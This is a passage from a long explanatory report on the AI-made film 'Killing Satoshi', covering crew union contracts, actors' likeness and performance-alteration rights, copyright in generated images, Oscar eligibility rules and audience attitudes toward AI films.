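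This is good evidence against a mass replacement of creative workers up to 2025, but much weaker evidence about the grey box. The exposure measures assess how well AI can perform the tasks in a job, and one looks specifically at large language models, which produce text. A lighting electrician's job appears to have low exposure on a measure like that, because software can't carry a lamp up a ladder. But Liman's software makes the lamp unnecessary, which the measures weren't designed to detect. The more than 20 interviews covered post-production, effects, animation, motion graphics and software, but not set building or lighting. The data also end before Liman started filming.

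A second problem is that workers hide their use of AI. One video editor told the interviewers that admitting to it might make the editor look "expendable", so employers may not know how much of the work AI already does.

Other writers blame AI. People Matters' *Layoffs hit Hollywood* reports that Los Angeles County lost 6,700 film and sound jobs in the year to May 2026, "as AI reshapes production". Its evidence for AI's role is a cryptocurrency news site's claim that AI can cut animation costs by up to 90%. The continuing decline in filming might explain a fall of that size. AI could also have contributed, but the number alone can't show whether it did.

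Less data is available for Britain. Pact says independent film has fewer jobs but gives no figures. The increase in television projects suggests that some British crews were getting American work. An American production that uses one London stage for 20 days provides less of that work than one that builds sets at Pinewood for months.

### What the crew unions' contracts say about AI

The main British agreement for crews on large films (Pact/Bectu, 2021) applies to films with a budget of at least £30 million (roughly $40 million). *Killing Satoshi*'s budget qualifies, but nobody has said whether the production followed the agreement. It sets a standard week of 55 hours and rules for overtime, night work, meals and travel. It has no rules on AI or on how many people a producer must hire. The *Pact Bectu Construction Crew Agreement For Major Motion Pictures* (Pact/Bectu, 2026) covers set builders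 separately, with the same budget threshold.

The £30 million threshold could become a problem if AI does make films cheaper, because a producer who uses AI to cut a budget from £40 million to £25 million would no longer be covered by the agreement. In June, after talks with Bectu on lower budgets had failed, Pact (2026) said that no crew agreement had ever covered British films below £30 million. Pact then published its own recommended terms for films costing between £1 million and £10 million, but these are voluntary and don't mention AI. Pact also promises in its AI principles that AI "will never replace human creativeness", but the principles are guidance for producers and give crews no rights.

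The American crew union has detailed rules. IATSE's *Basic Agreement of 2024* runs until 31 July 2027 and covers about 50,000 craftspeople, most of them in the Los Angeles area, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What’s in the new IATSE deal?* (2024). Its article on AI begins by confirming that producers may use new technology, including for creative work, and may require employees to use it. In return:

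- An employee who writes prompts or supervises an AI system stays under the union contract while doing so.
- A producer may not make employees supply prompts in a way that displaces anyone the contract covers.
- Employees can ask for a consultation when they have to use AI, if the schedule allows time for it.
- The producer pays the legal costs if somebody sues over AI output that an employee made at work, unless the employee was grossly negligent or broke the producer's rules.
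- The two sides set up training, which they call the "preferred method" of dealing with the effects of new technology.

The ban on displacement may not protect workers whom a studio never hires. If a studio makes a gaffer write prompts for a lighting program and then dismisses two electricians because of those prompts, the union would have a good case. But if the studio plans the film from the start for an evenly lit grey room, it never hires the electricians, and it's hard to say whom the gaffer's prompts displaced. The first rule is more useful because it could bring AI artists into the union when they do work that the contract already covers.

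Some local branches won other protections. The property craftspeople's branch won advance notice when an employer plans to subcontract their work, and 25% more severance pay for members with at least twelve qualifying years, according to IATSE Local 44's *2024 Summary of Basic Agreement Negotiations* (2024). The notice requirement would matter if a studio subcontracted its set work to a company like Acme, but it wouldn't prevent the studio from doing so.

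In *AI & the Film Industry*, an article from Duke University, Hannan (2026) argues that IATSE should demand minimum staffing in its next negotiations, as the writers' union did in 2023. Either side has until 1 May 2027 to ask to renegotiate. A minimum would require producers to hire, say, five electricians even if the set had no lamps to move, which the present rules don't do. Producers would object that they were paying people to stand around, and some would film elsewhere. The agreement mainly protects people hired in Los Angeles County, so a minimum would have done little for Liman's crew in London.

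## What may be done to an actor's performance or a real person's face

Actors have more say over AI than film crews do, because their unions and some legislators have written rules about copying faces and voices. How much those rules protect the cast of *Killing Satoshi* depends partly on how the producers intend to use the footage, and their stated plans have changed since February.

### From "change, add to" to "will not be altered"

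In the British casting notice, the producers reserved the right to "change, add to, take from, translate, reformat or reprocess" an actor's performance with generative AI. That included adjusting lips, faces and bodies, according to the film site JoBlo. They also said they would not create a recognisable digital replica of an actor without "prior written consent". Engadget reported that there would be no replicas at all, but Dark Horizons' *Liman’s “Killing Satoshi” Reveals AI Usage* included the consent condition. The condition matters because a producer can ask for that consent when the actor signs the contract.

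The original notice also warned applicants that they might be "sharing scenes with AI-generated performers". The A.V. Club reported that the producers later called this line inaccurate and said every actor in the film was a real person. Outsiders can't tell whether the line was a drafting mistake or an abandoned plan, but the producers have been consistent since then. In May, Liman said at Google I/O that he "wasn't going to do any computer-generated performances", according to PPC Land. That could still allow generated passers-by on a Las Vegas street, if he doesn't count background figures as performances.

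Variety also quoted an unnamed source who said that if an actor's delivery didn't match the movement, the production wouldn't need a reshoot because "We'd just use AI to make it look better." The source added that nobody would be made to say anything new. By April the position had changed. Kavanaugh told TheWrap, "The performances are the performances," and TheWrap wrote that the actors' work "will not be altered."

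The notice is compatible with the April promise if the producers reserved a right and then decided not to use it. The plan the unnamed source described contradicts the promise, so either the plan changed or the source was wrong. PPC Land reports that Liman rewrote and reshot scenes that didn't work, which is some evidence that the plan changed.

Deadline's report in May is harder to reconcile with the promise. It said the film would include AI-altered versions of Vladimir Putin, Kim Jong Un, Eric Trump and the technology executives Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Jack Dorsey. Actors play all six, and Ruimy wrote that software would make their faces look more like the real people's. The A.V. Club pointed out that this contradicted what the production had said a month earlier. Kavanaugh could argue that a performance consists of movement and voice, and that a new face is a kind of make-up.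 But TheWrap had also written that audiences would see the actors' actual footage, which can't be true of a face that software has turned into Zuckerberg's.

Changing the camera angle causes a similar problem. Equipment on Liman's stage recorded the actors' likenesses from all sides, and his team could change angles in post-production, according to PPC Land. If Affleck looked past the main camera and Liman later wants him from the front, the artists have to build that view of his face from other cameras or generate it with software. TBL Cinemas' *Pete Davidson & Gal Gadot’s AI Movie Will Satirize Jeff Bezos* calls the film's process Performance Capture Animation. In ordinary performance capture, a computer records an actor's movements and uses them to animate a figure. Nobody has said how many shots of *Killing Satoshi*, if any, use animated figures in place of the filmed actors.

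### Where an adjustment becomes a new performance

Even if the producers keep the April promise, they will change how the acting looks, because the software replaces the light on every face. In the invented terrace scene, relighting gave Affleck's left cheek a brightness of 0.7 and his right cheek 0.1. Suppose a muscle tightens in his jaw and darkens the skin by a tenth. The brightness drops by 0.07 on the left cheek but by only 0.01 on the right, where most viewers would miss it. Liman can therefore decide after the shoot, by moving the virtual sun, whether the audience sees that Wright is nervous.

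Cinematographers have always been able to shape a performance with lighting. In *The Godfather*, Gordon Willis hung the lamps above Marlon Brando so that his eyes were often in shadow. But Brando could see where the lamps were and act accordingly. Affleck could at best work from Braham's lighting plan, and he couldn't adjust his performance if Liman changed the plan in the thirtieth week.

Editors also change performances when they choose the angriest of six takes or cut away before a smile fades, but the actor did get that angry and did smile. A sensible place to draw the line is where viewers judge a character by something the actor never did. By that test, relighting a face still adjusts the existing performance, and moving a gesture a few frames earlier to match the words probably does too, but adding a flinch creates a new performance.

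A change to an actor's performance can alter few pixels and still reverse the meaning of a whole film. In 2025 the Indian company Eros re-released its 2013 film *Raanjhanaa* with a new ending, as described in The Business Standard's *AI is rewiring the world’s most prolific film industry*. The hero dies in the original, but in the new version he opens his eyes and his lover smiles through her tears. The lead actor, Dhanush, said that the change had "stripped the film of its very soul".

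The same article describes NeuralGarage, a company in Bengaluru that alters an actor's lips and jaw to match dubbed dialogue. This is a larger change, since the actor never made those mouth shapes, but it matters much less because viewers learn nothing about the character that wasn't in the original scene. Some of the broad wording in Liman's casting notice, such as "translate" and the reference to lips, may have been meant for dubbing, which would be a fairly ordinary request because the producers need to sell the film in many countries.

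David Fincher's *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth*, a Netflix film starring Brad Pitt, has harder cases. The lead actors weren't available for a beach sequence, so Fincher filmed the beach without them, scanned them, recorded how they walked and added them later. *Did David Fincher's AI Brad Pitt Just Hand Hollywood the Blueprint* (Strange, 2026) reports that he also used AI to insert dialogue and adjust mouths to match. Fincher says that "there are no sliders that allow me to change performance" and calls the actors' behaviour sacred. His claim fits the beach sequence, because the actors did the walking, but it is less convincing for the new dialogue unless they also recorded the lines.

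Strange never noticed the AI while watching but still disliked what Fincher had done and would have preferred a body double filmed from behind. Someone with that view would object to the altered faces in *Killing Satoshi* even if they looked perfect.

### Gadot's six months and a minor actor's afternoon

Gadot called her contract the longest she had ever worked on. She said in an excerpt in Ynetnews' *Gal Gadot defends AI use in new film* (2026) that her lawyers went through "every scenario we could think about" involving AI. If she signed before filming began at the end of February, the lawyers must have started by about the end of August 2025. Variety announced the film around then, more than five months before the public learned how Liman would make it.

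The terms of Gadot's contract are private. She wanted to keep AI away from her performance entirely, but the contract can't have done that, because AI supplies the light on her face. It probably forbids changes to her expressions, movements and voice, and perhaps limits what Acme may do with the recording of her likeness. She also said that AI in the film is only "for sets and the lighting". If Deadline is right about the six public figures, that is true of her own scenes but not of the whole film.

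A contract is also useful only if someone can detect a breach. Gadot had not seen any shots by the end of August. To check her scenes, she or her lawyers would have to compare the finished shots with the original takes. A right to see both would protect her better than a general ban on alterations, but she hasn't said whether she has that right.

The production hired 107 cast members, and most of them had much less bargaining power. An actor who answered the February notice to play a hotel clerk for one afternoon, for example, had to accept the clause about changing the performance or lose the part. Hiring a lawyer for even a day might have cost more than the part paid. The producers may have rewritten the clause for everyone after the press coverage. If they didn't, the actor is relying on what Kavanaugh told a journalist, which would be difficult to enforce.

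British law adds little protection. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a producer needs a performer's consent to record a performance and copy the recording, but an ordinary acting contract gives that consent. The Act also lets performers object to distortions that damage their reputation, but only in live broadcasts and sound recordings, so the clerk could not use this right against a film. Data protection law applies to a scan of the clerk's face and lets the clerk ask what data Acme holds, though Acme could probably rely on the contract to justify keeping the scan for this film.

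California and New York have each had a law since January 2025 against vague digital replica clauses in actors' contracts. Broadly, a clause is unenforceable when three conditions are all met: it lets a producer use a replica for work the actor would have done in person, it doesn't describe the uses reasonably specifically, and the actor had neither a lawyer nor a suitable union agreement. An actor hired in London under English law probably couldn't rely on either statute. Even in Los Angeles, California's law might not help if the producer only changed the actor's smile, because it deals with replacing an actor's work, not retouching it.

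### What the actors' unions require

SAG-AFTRA's 2023 agreement with the studios ran until 30 June 2026, so it was in force when Liman filmed. Under it, a producer who scanned an actor at work to make a digital replica needed the actor's clear consent and had to give a reasonably specific description of the intended use. If the consent was part of the employment contract, the actor had to sign or initial it separately.

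When a replica appears in extra scenes of the same film, the actor gets paid for the number of days the producer estimates those scenes would have taken in person. The minimum day rate at the time of the shoot was $1,246, so a replica that saved two days of work would earn the actor at least $2,492. For a replica made from old footage without the actor's participation, the two sides have to negotiate a price, and the agreement sets no minimum.

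The protection against alterations is weaker. Studios don't need consent to digitally alter a performance if the footage remains substantially as performed or scripted, although Reuters wrote, in a report published by The Business Standard, that they can't do so without informed consent. Studios can also make changes for purposes such as timing, continuity, cosmetics, visual effects and "an adjustment in dialogue", and the agreement sets no separate fee for an alteration. The table shows how these terms would probably apply to the examples above.

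| Change | Consent needed under the 2023 agreement? |
|---|---|
| Moving the sun to the other side of Affleck's face | No, it is a visual effect |
| Moving a gesture a few frames earlier | No, it is a change of timing |
| Matching lips to a foreign-language dub | No, the agreement exempts this |
| Adding a flinch | Probably, though a producer could call it a small adjustment |
| Giving an actor Zuckerberg's face | Probably, though a producer could call it cosmetic |
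| Making a dead character open his eyes | Yes |
| Adding a scanned actor to a beach scene | Yes, with pay for the days saved |

The unnamed source's idea of using AI to make a delivery "look better" falls in the uncertain part of this table. The union could argue that a better delivery is a different performance, and the producer could answer that the words and the scene are the same. The actors whose faces are altered have approved the changes, according to TBL Cinemas, which settles the question of consent but not of pay.

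Equity could offer actors less because it was still negotiating AI protections when the notice appeared in February. Two months earlier, it had asked members working in film and television whether they would refuse digital scanning on set to win those protections. Turnout was 75%, and more than 99% of those who voted said yes. But the vote only tested opinion, so it did not legally protect anyone who refused. Soon afterwards, Liman recorded actors' likenesses from all sides in a London showroom.

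Neither the producers nor the unions have said which agreement covered the shoot, and the location isn't enough to determine it. SAG-AFTRA's Global Rule One requires members to work only under its contracts anywhere in the world, so Affleck and Davidson were probably on SAG-AFTRA terms. Gadot says the union asked her lawyers for advice, which is consistent with that but doesn't prove that the production had signed a SAG-AFTRA agreement.

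An actor hired through the British notice was more likely to be on the terms Equity has negotiated with Pact, the producers' association, or on a contract written by the producers' lawyers. British law doesn't require film producers to use union terms, so two people filmed and relit in the same scene could have had different rights over their faces.

### Playing Zuckerberg without asking him

The actor who plays Zuckerberg has agreed to the new face, but there is no report that Zuckerberg has. According to TBL Cinemas, Deadline reported that the Zuckerberg character has the most lines of the six, while Eric Trump promotes a "Trump coin" in one scene. Another film-maker, Adam Bhala Lough, has already done something similar, deepfaking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a film about AI (Nolan, 2026, *A filmmaker deepfaked Sam Altman for his movie about AI*).

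Film-makers in Britain and the United States can generally portray living people in a drama without permission. They usually create the likeness with casting, wigs and make-up, and Affleck wore prosthetics for this film. Using AI to complete the resemblance doesn't automatically make the portrayal illegal, but it produces a closer copy of the face, and American courts have sometimes been less lenient towards close computer-made copies.

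#### Britain

British law gives people no general right to control the use of their own face. A celebrity can sue for passing off if the public would wrongly believe they had endorsed something. Rihanna won such a case against Topshop in 2015 over a T-shirt with her photograph on it. But few viewers would think that Putin had endorsed *Killing Satoshi*. A person can also sue for misuse of private information if the script reveals something like a medical condition, however the film-makers create the face.

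Libel is the bigger risk. Claimants have to show serious harm to their reputation, and film-makers who rely on truth as a defence must then prove it. Fictional names don't necessarily protect them. In 1934 Princess Irina Yusupov won £25,000 from MGM in London because viewers could recognise her in a character in *Rasputin and the Empress*. The makers of *Killing Satoshi* are using real names and adding realistic faces, so it would be hard for them to argue that they meant someone else.

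#### California

California lets people sue over the commercial use of their name, voice or likeness, with statutory minimum damages of $750. But free speech protections limit that right. The actress Olivia de Havilland sued over the television drama *Feud*, in which Catherine Zeta-Jones played her, and lost on appeal in 2018. The court held that the makers didn't need her permission and didn't have to pay her.

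Zuckerberg's lawyers might prefer a 2013 case about a football video game. Electronic Arts had copied the college quarterback Sam Keller, down to his height, and shown him playing football. A federal appeals court ruled that free speech didn't defeat his claim at that stage, because the company had added too little of its own to the likeness. An AI-made face is also a close copy, but Liman puts it in a story with invented scenes and dialogue. That makes *Feud* the better comparison, and a court would probably side with him.

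#### New York

In New York, people can sue anyone who uses their name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade without their written consent. The state's highest court ruled in 2018 that a computer-generated figure can count as a portrait. Lindsay Lohan, who had sued over a character in *Grand Theft Auto V*, still lost because the character wasn't recognisably her. Liman's Zuckerberg is supposed to be recognisable, so that defence wouldn't work for the film.

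The producers would have to rely on a different rule, that fiction and satire generally don't count as advertising or trade. The rule has an exception for a largely invented story that its makers present as a true biography. Christopher Porco, a convicted murderer, relied on this exception to sue over a Lifetime film about his crime, and an appeals court let the case proceed in 2017. The same court dismissed it in 2021 because the film was broadly accurate and viewers could tell parts were dramatised.

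#### Satire or a true story

The producers are billing the film as satire in the manner of *South Park* and *Saturday Night Live* to ease legal tensions, according to TBL Cinemas. That is a sensible defence, since a viewer who recognises a joke is less likely to take it as fact, but in April the producers called the film a "true story". In 2024 a federal judge in California let Fiona Harvey's libel claim against Netflix over *Baby Reindeer* go ahead, partly because the series had opened with the words "This is a true story". The judge dismissed her claim over the use of her likeness.

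The same could happen here, because what the characters do is legally riskier than how they look. The producers' synopsis, given to TheWrap, lists Dorsey and Zuckerberg among the people funding a campaign "to destroy one man", and TheWrap adds that Wright survives many assassination attempts. If the film implies that either man paid for an attempted murder, he could sue for libel even if the actor looked nothing like him. In an American court, he would have to prove that the film-makers knew the accusation was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. In an English court, the film-makers would have to prove the accusation was true if they used truth as their defence.

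A realistic face could be more misleading once a scene is shared outside the film. Someone could post ten seconds of Zuckerberg discussing Wright without the title, credits or surrounding jokes, and some viewers would take it for leaked video. The producers could reduce that risk by putting a label in the picture, at least in trailers, but they haven't said whether they will.

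## Whether buyers and audiences will accept the film

Any company that buys *Killing Satoshi* also takes on those legal risks. Patrick Wachsberger's company 193, a sales agent, offered the film to buyers at Cannes in May. Sales agents sell distribution rights on the producers' behalf, usually country by country. Wachsberger is an experienced salesman who used to co-chair Lionsgate's film division and was a producer of *CODA*, which won the Oscar for best picture.

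The film still had no American distributor when Ruimy wrote about it on 22 May. Neither 193 nor the producers appear to have announced one since, and there is no release date. Foreign distributors may have bought it without announcing it.

### Why the missing sale proves little

Six months without a buyer is not unusual. The week Ruimy's report came out, his site also reported that Netflix had bought *Sacrifice*, with Chris Evans and Anya Taylor-Joy, nine months after critics panned it at the Toronto festival. Buyers could watch *Sacrifice*, but Liman's film was still in post-production when 193 took it to Cannes, so they had to judge it mostly on the script, the cast and whatever shots were ready.

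They also had reasons to hesitate that have nothing to do with AI. The High Court has ruled that the main character did not invent Bitcoin, one of his backers reportedly helped pay for the film, and the script puts living billionaires in a plot against him. naTemat.pl reports that cryptocurrency enthusiasts, an obvious audience for the film, are furious about the story. Kavanaugh's earlier company, Relativity Media, filed for bankruptcy in 2015, which might make a buyer ask for stronger guarantees.

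A sale would be just as hard to interpret, because a streaming company might buy the film cheaply for its stars, Gadot and Davidson, and play down the AI. The prices offered and the reasons for them would be better evidence. If several companies offered less than they would pay for a similar thriller, and cited hostile audiences or unclear ownership, the use of AI would clearly be costing the producers money.

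How much hostility they can afford depends on how much the method saved. Cinemas keep roughly half of what people pay for tickets, so a saving makes up for a loss in ticket sales of about twice its size. As a share of the audience,

share who can stay away = saving ÷ (0.5 × ticket sales without AI).

Suppose a version without AI would have cost $100 million and sold $200 million worth of tickets, with half of that going to the producers. The AI version saves $30 million, so the producers make more money with it if fewer than 30% of those customers stay away because of the AI. But if the version without AI would also have cost $70 million, which is within the range for comparable thrillers, the producers saved nothing, and any lost customers would leave them worse off. Income from streaming and television would change these numbers, but not the basic trade-off.

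### What a distributor has to be able to buy

A distributor normally buys an exclusive licence to show a film in certain countries for a number of years. The producers can sell exclusive rights only to what they own, so the buyer's lawyers check the "chain of title", the contracts through which the writer, designers, actors and composer passed their rights to the production. The lawyers also expect insurance against claims for libel, invasion of privacy and copyright infringement.

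When a film uses generated images, the lawyers also have to check whether anybody owns the images and whether somebody else could sue over them.

#### American copyright

American copyright covers only what a human created. In a January 2025 report on generative AI, the US Copyright Office concluded that written prompts alone don't give a person enough control over a picture to be its author. But someone who feeds their own drawing into an AI program keeps the copyright in whatever parts of it remain visible in the result. The Office's example was *Rose Enigma*, which the artist Kris Kashtanova made this way from a hand drawing.

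This helps *Killing Satoshi* because Scholl's team fed drawings and renderings into the software. In the invented terrace scene, the production would own the layout of the steps, the railing and the view if viewers can still recognise Scholl's design. It probably wouldn't own any cracks in the stone or boats on the horizon that the software added.

People can also hold copyright in the way they select and combine generated material. In the same month, the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a picture whose maker had used AI to replace one part after another until he was satisfied. The AI artists on *Killing Satoshi* may be doing something similar when they correct a shot, but they would need records of their choices to prove it. Producers registering a film must disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial and exclude it from their claim.

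In the best-known court case, computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his AI system as its only author. A federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. The ruling has limited bearing on the film because Liman's producers would never name the software as the author. Jason Allen's case is closer to theirs, because he says he wrote at least 624 prompts to make a prize-winning picture and wants copyright in the result. He sued the Copyright Office in 2024, and the court had not decided the case by early 2026.

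#### British copyright

British law is more generous. Under the 1988 Copyright Act, a computer-made picture with no human author gets 50 years of protection, and the rights go to whoever arranged its creation, which on a film would usually be the producer. Lawyers disagree about whether this rule is compatible with the modern requirement that a work show its author's own creative choices, and the government has proposed abolishing the rule.

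Losing that rule would do the producers little harm, because the Act separately protects a film as a recording of moving images. A recording doesn't have to be original, as long as it isn't a copy of an earlier film. The producers would therefore have rights in the finished recording even if software had made every frame.

The table applies both countries' rules to the terrace.

| Part of the scene | United States | Britain |
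|---|---|---|
| Affleck's filmed performance | Protected | Protected |
| Scholl's drawings and 3D models | Protected | Protected |
| Generated terrace based on his design | Design protected, added details probably not | Design protected, added details possibly for 50 years |
| Generated sea made from a written prompt alone | Probably not protected | Possibly protected for 50 years |
| Finished film, with editing and sound | Protected, apart from the purely AI-made parts | Protected as a recording |

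In either country, copying the whole film would infringe the rights in the script, the footage of the actors, the editing and the music. The gap in American protection matters only if somebody takes a generated image by itself, such as two seconds of empty Antarctic ice, which would hardly hurt ticket sales. Such copying could hurt a fantasy film whose owners want to sell toys and games based on a generated world, but a thriller about Craig Wright has little merchandise of that kind to sell.

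#### Lawsuits by other copyright owners

Infringing other people's copyrights is a bigger worry for a distributor. A generated hotel might closely resemble a photographer's picture. In the United States, a distributor can be liable for showing such an image even if it didn't know where the image came from. The law sets damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work copied, and up to $150,000 if the copying was deliberate. Those amounts are small for a $70 million film, but a court could also order the distributor to stop showing it. Liman's artists could at least replace the hotel without bringing the actors back.

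Owners of the pictures and films used to train a model would normally sue the company that trained it rather than the film's distributor, which copied nothing from them. Disney and Universal sued the image company Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September. That month all three sued MiniMax, a Chinese company that makes a video generator. These studios are also possible buyers of *Killing Satoshi*. A studio would look foolish if it released a film made with a program it was suing over, so its lawyers would want to know which program Acme used.

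Courts have given AI companies some support. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for Anthropic and Meta on whether training language models on books was fair use, the American exception that allows some unlicensed copying. The judge in Anthropic's case ruled that fair use did not cover building a library of pirated books, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Both cases were about text, and the judge in Meta's case stressed that other authors might win with better evidence of harm to their sales.

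London's High Court rejected most of Getty Images' case against Stability AI in November 2025. It held that an image model that doesn't store copies of the pictures it was trained on isn't an illegal copy. Getty won permission to appeal. The British government had favoured letting AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owners opted out, but it dropped that preference in March 2026. So a buyer can't treat the law as settled in either country.

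Acme says that its material is ethically sourced, and a buyer can ask it to back that claim with a contractual promise to cover any losses. But Acme is a young company, and it could pay only as much as its assets and insurance cover.

### What the Academy's rules allow

An Oscar campaign can help sell a film, and AI-generated sets don't disqualify a film from the awards. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars* introduced its first wording on generative AI. Under the current version, quoted in the Daily Herald, AI tools "neither help nor harm the chances of achieving a nomination". Voters are supposed to consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative work. Binns and Thomas (2026) point out that this leaves voters to decide whether people really directed a film's creative choices.

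In May, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences added two firmer rules in its *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026). Acting nominations are open only to credited roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent", and screenplays are eligible only if people wrote them. The Academy may also ask film-makers how they used AI and who did the creative work.

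Schenk's script should qualify, and so should Affleck and Gadot if the artists change only the light on them. The actors with altered faces are less certain to qualify. A human performed each role and reportedly approved the change, but a voter can't easily tell how much of Zuckerberg's sneer came from the actor. The Academy hasn't said how it would treat even the most obvious test of the rule, an AI-generated performance by the late Val Kilmer. Its chief executive, Bill Kramer, promised only to review such things "on a case-by-case basis", according to Euronews (2026).

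The Academy announced no similar restrictions for cinematography, production design or visual effects. *Avatar*, *Life of Pi* and *Gravity* all won the cinematography award with settings and lighting that artists largely made on computers. Braham's claim to the award would be harder to judge, because generative software may determine where some of the shadows fall. Scholl could show voters his drawings next to the finished shots.

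The film's best chance at an Oscar may be in visual effects. Under the Academy's new rules, members must watch three-minute reels of shots before and after the effects work to vote in the final round. Voters would probably remember a reel in which a grey car showroom becomes Antigua.

The film has almost certainly missed this year's awards. To qualify, it would have to open in cinemas by 31 December, and the last deadline for general entries was 12 November. If it comes out in 2027, it will compete under rules that the Academy hasn't published yet.

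#### The film that the Animation Branch rejected

In November the Academy had to apply its rules to *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a science-fiction feature by Zack London, who makes AI videos on YouTube under the name Gossip Goblin. Generative AI made every image in the film, according to CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026). The film's producer, the AI company Fable Studio, submitted it for best animated feature.

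The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *99th Academy Awards* (2026) doesn't include it in the list of 38 eligible films. Cartoon Contender's *2027 Oscars* (2026), relying on an IndieWire report, says the Academy's Animation Branch rejected it because it didn't meet the definition of animation, which requires someone to create the characters' movement "by any human means".

London says his team of about 31 people worked 60-hour weeks for a year. That is a lot of work, but the definition depends on how the movement was created. An animator who poses a puppet 24 times for each second of film creates its movement, whereas London's team chose and corrected movement that a program had produced.

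Fable plans to appeal, and the Academy has changed its mind before. Cartoon Contender's *Gods Don’t Give Gifts* (2026) recounts that the Animation Branch first rejected Richard Linklater's *Apollo 10½* because artists had drawn over live footage, then accepted it after the film-makers argued that they had used the technique in less than a fifth of the film. Fable can't use that argument, since AI made all of its images. The same article notes that Pixar used a machine-learning program for the fire characters in *Elemental*, so the Academy would have trouble banning AI from the category altogether.

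The rejection has little bearing on *Killing Satoshi*, because Affleck performed his own movements and the film couldn't enter the animation category anyway. That category requires animation of the main subjects in at least 75% of the running time. Even *Gods Don't Give Gifts* isn't out of the Oscars completely. *An Ai-generated movie has been excluded from the Oscar race* (El Khyat, 2026) reports that Fable also entered it for director, adapted screenplay and visual effects.

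Oscar voters have so far tolerated smaller uses of AI. Binns and Thomas trace the new rules to the 2025 awards season, when critics objected to AI-altered voices in *The Brutalist* and *Emilia Pérez*. Adrien Brody still won best actor for *The Brutalist*, and Zoe Saldaña won best supporting actress for *Emilia Pérez*.

### What people say about AI and what they do

*AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following* (Cheng, 2026) reports that younger audiences resist the idea of AI-generated films. A Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults in June 2025 also found concern about AI more generally. Half said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, while 10% were more excited than concerned. And 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether people or AI had made a picture, video or text.

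Neither question was about going to the cinema. A person can want a label on AI video because of political fakes and still enjoy a thriller with an AI-generated beach. Even a question about "AI-generated films" would be a poor guide to demand for *Killing Satoshi*, because many people would imagine artificial actors. A distributor would learn more by describing the plot and cast to two similar groups, telling only one about the AI, and asking both whether they would buy a ticket.

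Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments of that kind with more than 27,000 people, who rated pieces of creative writing. On average, readers scored a piece about 6% lower when they believed AI had written it. The researchers varied the kind of writing and how they described the AI's role, but couldn't reliably get rid of the effect.

In a 2025 study, Martin Abel and Reed Johnson of Bowdoin College gave about 650 Americans the first half of a short story written by ChatGPT. They told half of the readers that ChatGPT wrote it and the other half that it was by Jason Brown, a human author. The readers who knew that ChatGPT wrote the story found it more predictable and less authentic. To read the ending, participants in both groups had to give up some of their payment for the study or some of their time, and the two groups gave up about the same amount. Almost 40% of the participants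 said afterwards that they would have paid less for a story by an AI.

So people who disliked the idea of an AI story still paid to finish one. That is somewhat encouraging for Liman, but Abel and Johnson's readers were already halfway through and wanted to know how the story ended. A cinema audience has to buy tickets and leave the house before seeing any of the film, when a bad reputation can do the most damage.

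Many people also can't recognise AI work. In November 2025 the music service Deezer published an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, who listened to three songs and had to say which ones AI had made. Only 3% got all three right. Random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time, so listeners did worse than chance, perhaps because they tend to assume that a person made a song. About half said it made them uncomfortable that they couldn't tell.

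Advertising shows a similar gap between critics and ordinary viewers. Artists attacked Coca-Cola's AI-generated Christmas advert in 2024, but it got the highest possible score from the research company System1, which measures how viewers feel as they watch. However, those viewers were rating a short, free advert with familiar red lorries, which is different from paying to see a two-hour film.

*Killing Satoshi* can't rely on audiences not noticing the AI, because its producers have advertised its use of AI so heavily. *The Brutalist* is a more hopeful example. It took about $50 million worldwide on a budget of less than $10 million, even though the argument about its use of AI was in the news while it was in cinemas. But it used AI mainly to correct the actors' Hungarian pronunciation, and viewers who accepted that might still object to a film whose settings are nearly all AI-generated.

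### What happened when AI films reached an audience

*Gods Don't Give Gifts* opened in a Los Angeles cinema on 4 December. CBS News called it the first major cinema release of a fully AI-made feature. Two days later, *First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered* (Camp, 2026) described the reviews as mixed. That is better than the film's harshest opponents expected, but because the film is so unusual, the mixed reviews may simply mean that critics disagree about AI.

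Nobody has published the takings for *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, and they won't show much about audience demand. According to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026), the run ends on 10 December and is meant to qualify the film for awards. If the cinema has 200 seats and shows the film five times a day, a sold-out week would mean 7,000 tickets. London has more than 1.5 million Instagram followers, so he could fill every seat with less than 0.5% of them.

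The bigger test comes on 22 January 2027, when Fable plans a wide American release. Some large cinema chains have agreed to show the film, according to Inquisitr, but others needed persuading. Its producer, Edward Saatchi, said the team calls it animation because this feels more natural to cinemas, and tells sceptical ones that "this is human-made". Human actors provided all the voices, and a human composer worked on the film. Liman's producers, who have a cast of film stars, could have made the same pitch far more easily, but they chose to call their film "fully-generated".

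London's film also has an unusually receptive audience, because his followers found him through AI videos, and his clips have more than a billion views. If they turn up in January, that will show only that fans of AI videos will pay to see a longer one. Gadot's fans came to her through films whose sets were built by people, physically or on computers, and some of them may be less receptive to AI-generated ones. A failure of London's film would be hard to interpret too, because most films by first-time directors struggle to find an audience, and his is an anthology of bleak, strange stories.

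The story may soften some of the hostility. London says that the film is fairly critical of AI and that he is aware of the irony. Viewers who hate AI could enjoy that irony, but *Killing Satoshi* offers nothing comparable.

Steven Soderbergh's documentary about John Lennon fared worse. It is built around the interview Lennon gave on the day he was killed, and Soderbergh used AI to make images to accompany the recording. Critics "viciously panned" the film at Cannes, according to Stereogum's *Of Course Grimes Is In The First AI Film To Screen* (2026). Stereogum is openly hostile to AI films and argues that people don't want to watch them, so its summary may be harsher than the average review. Soderbergh is widely admired, but his reputation evidently didn't protect the film from bad reviews.

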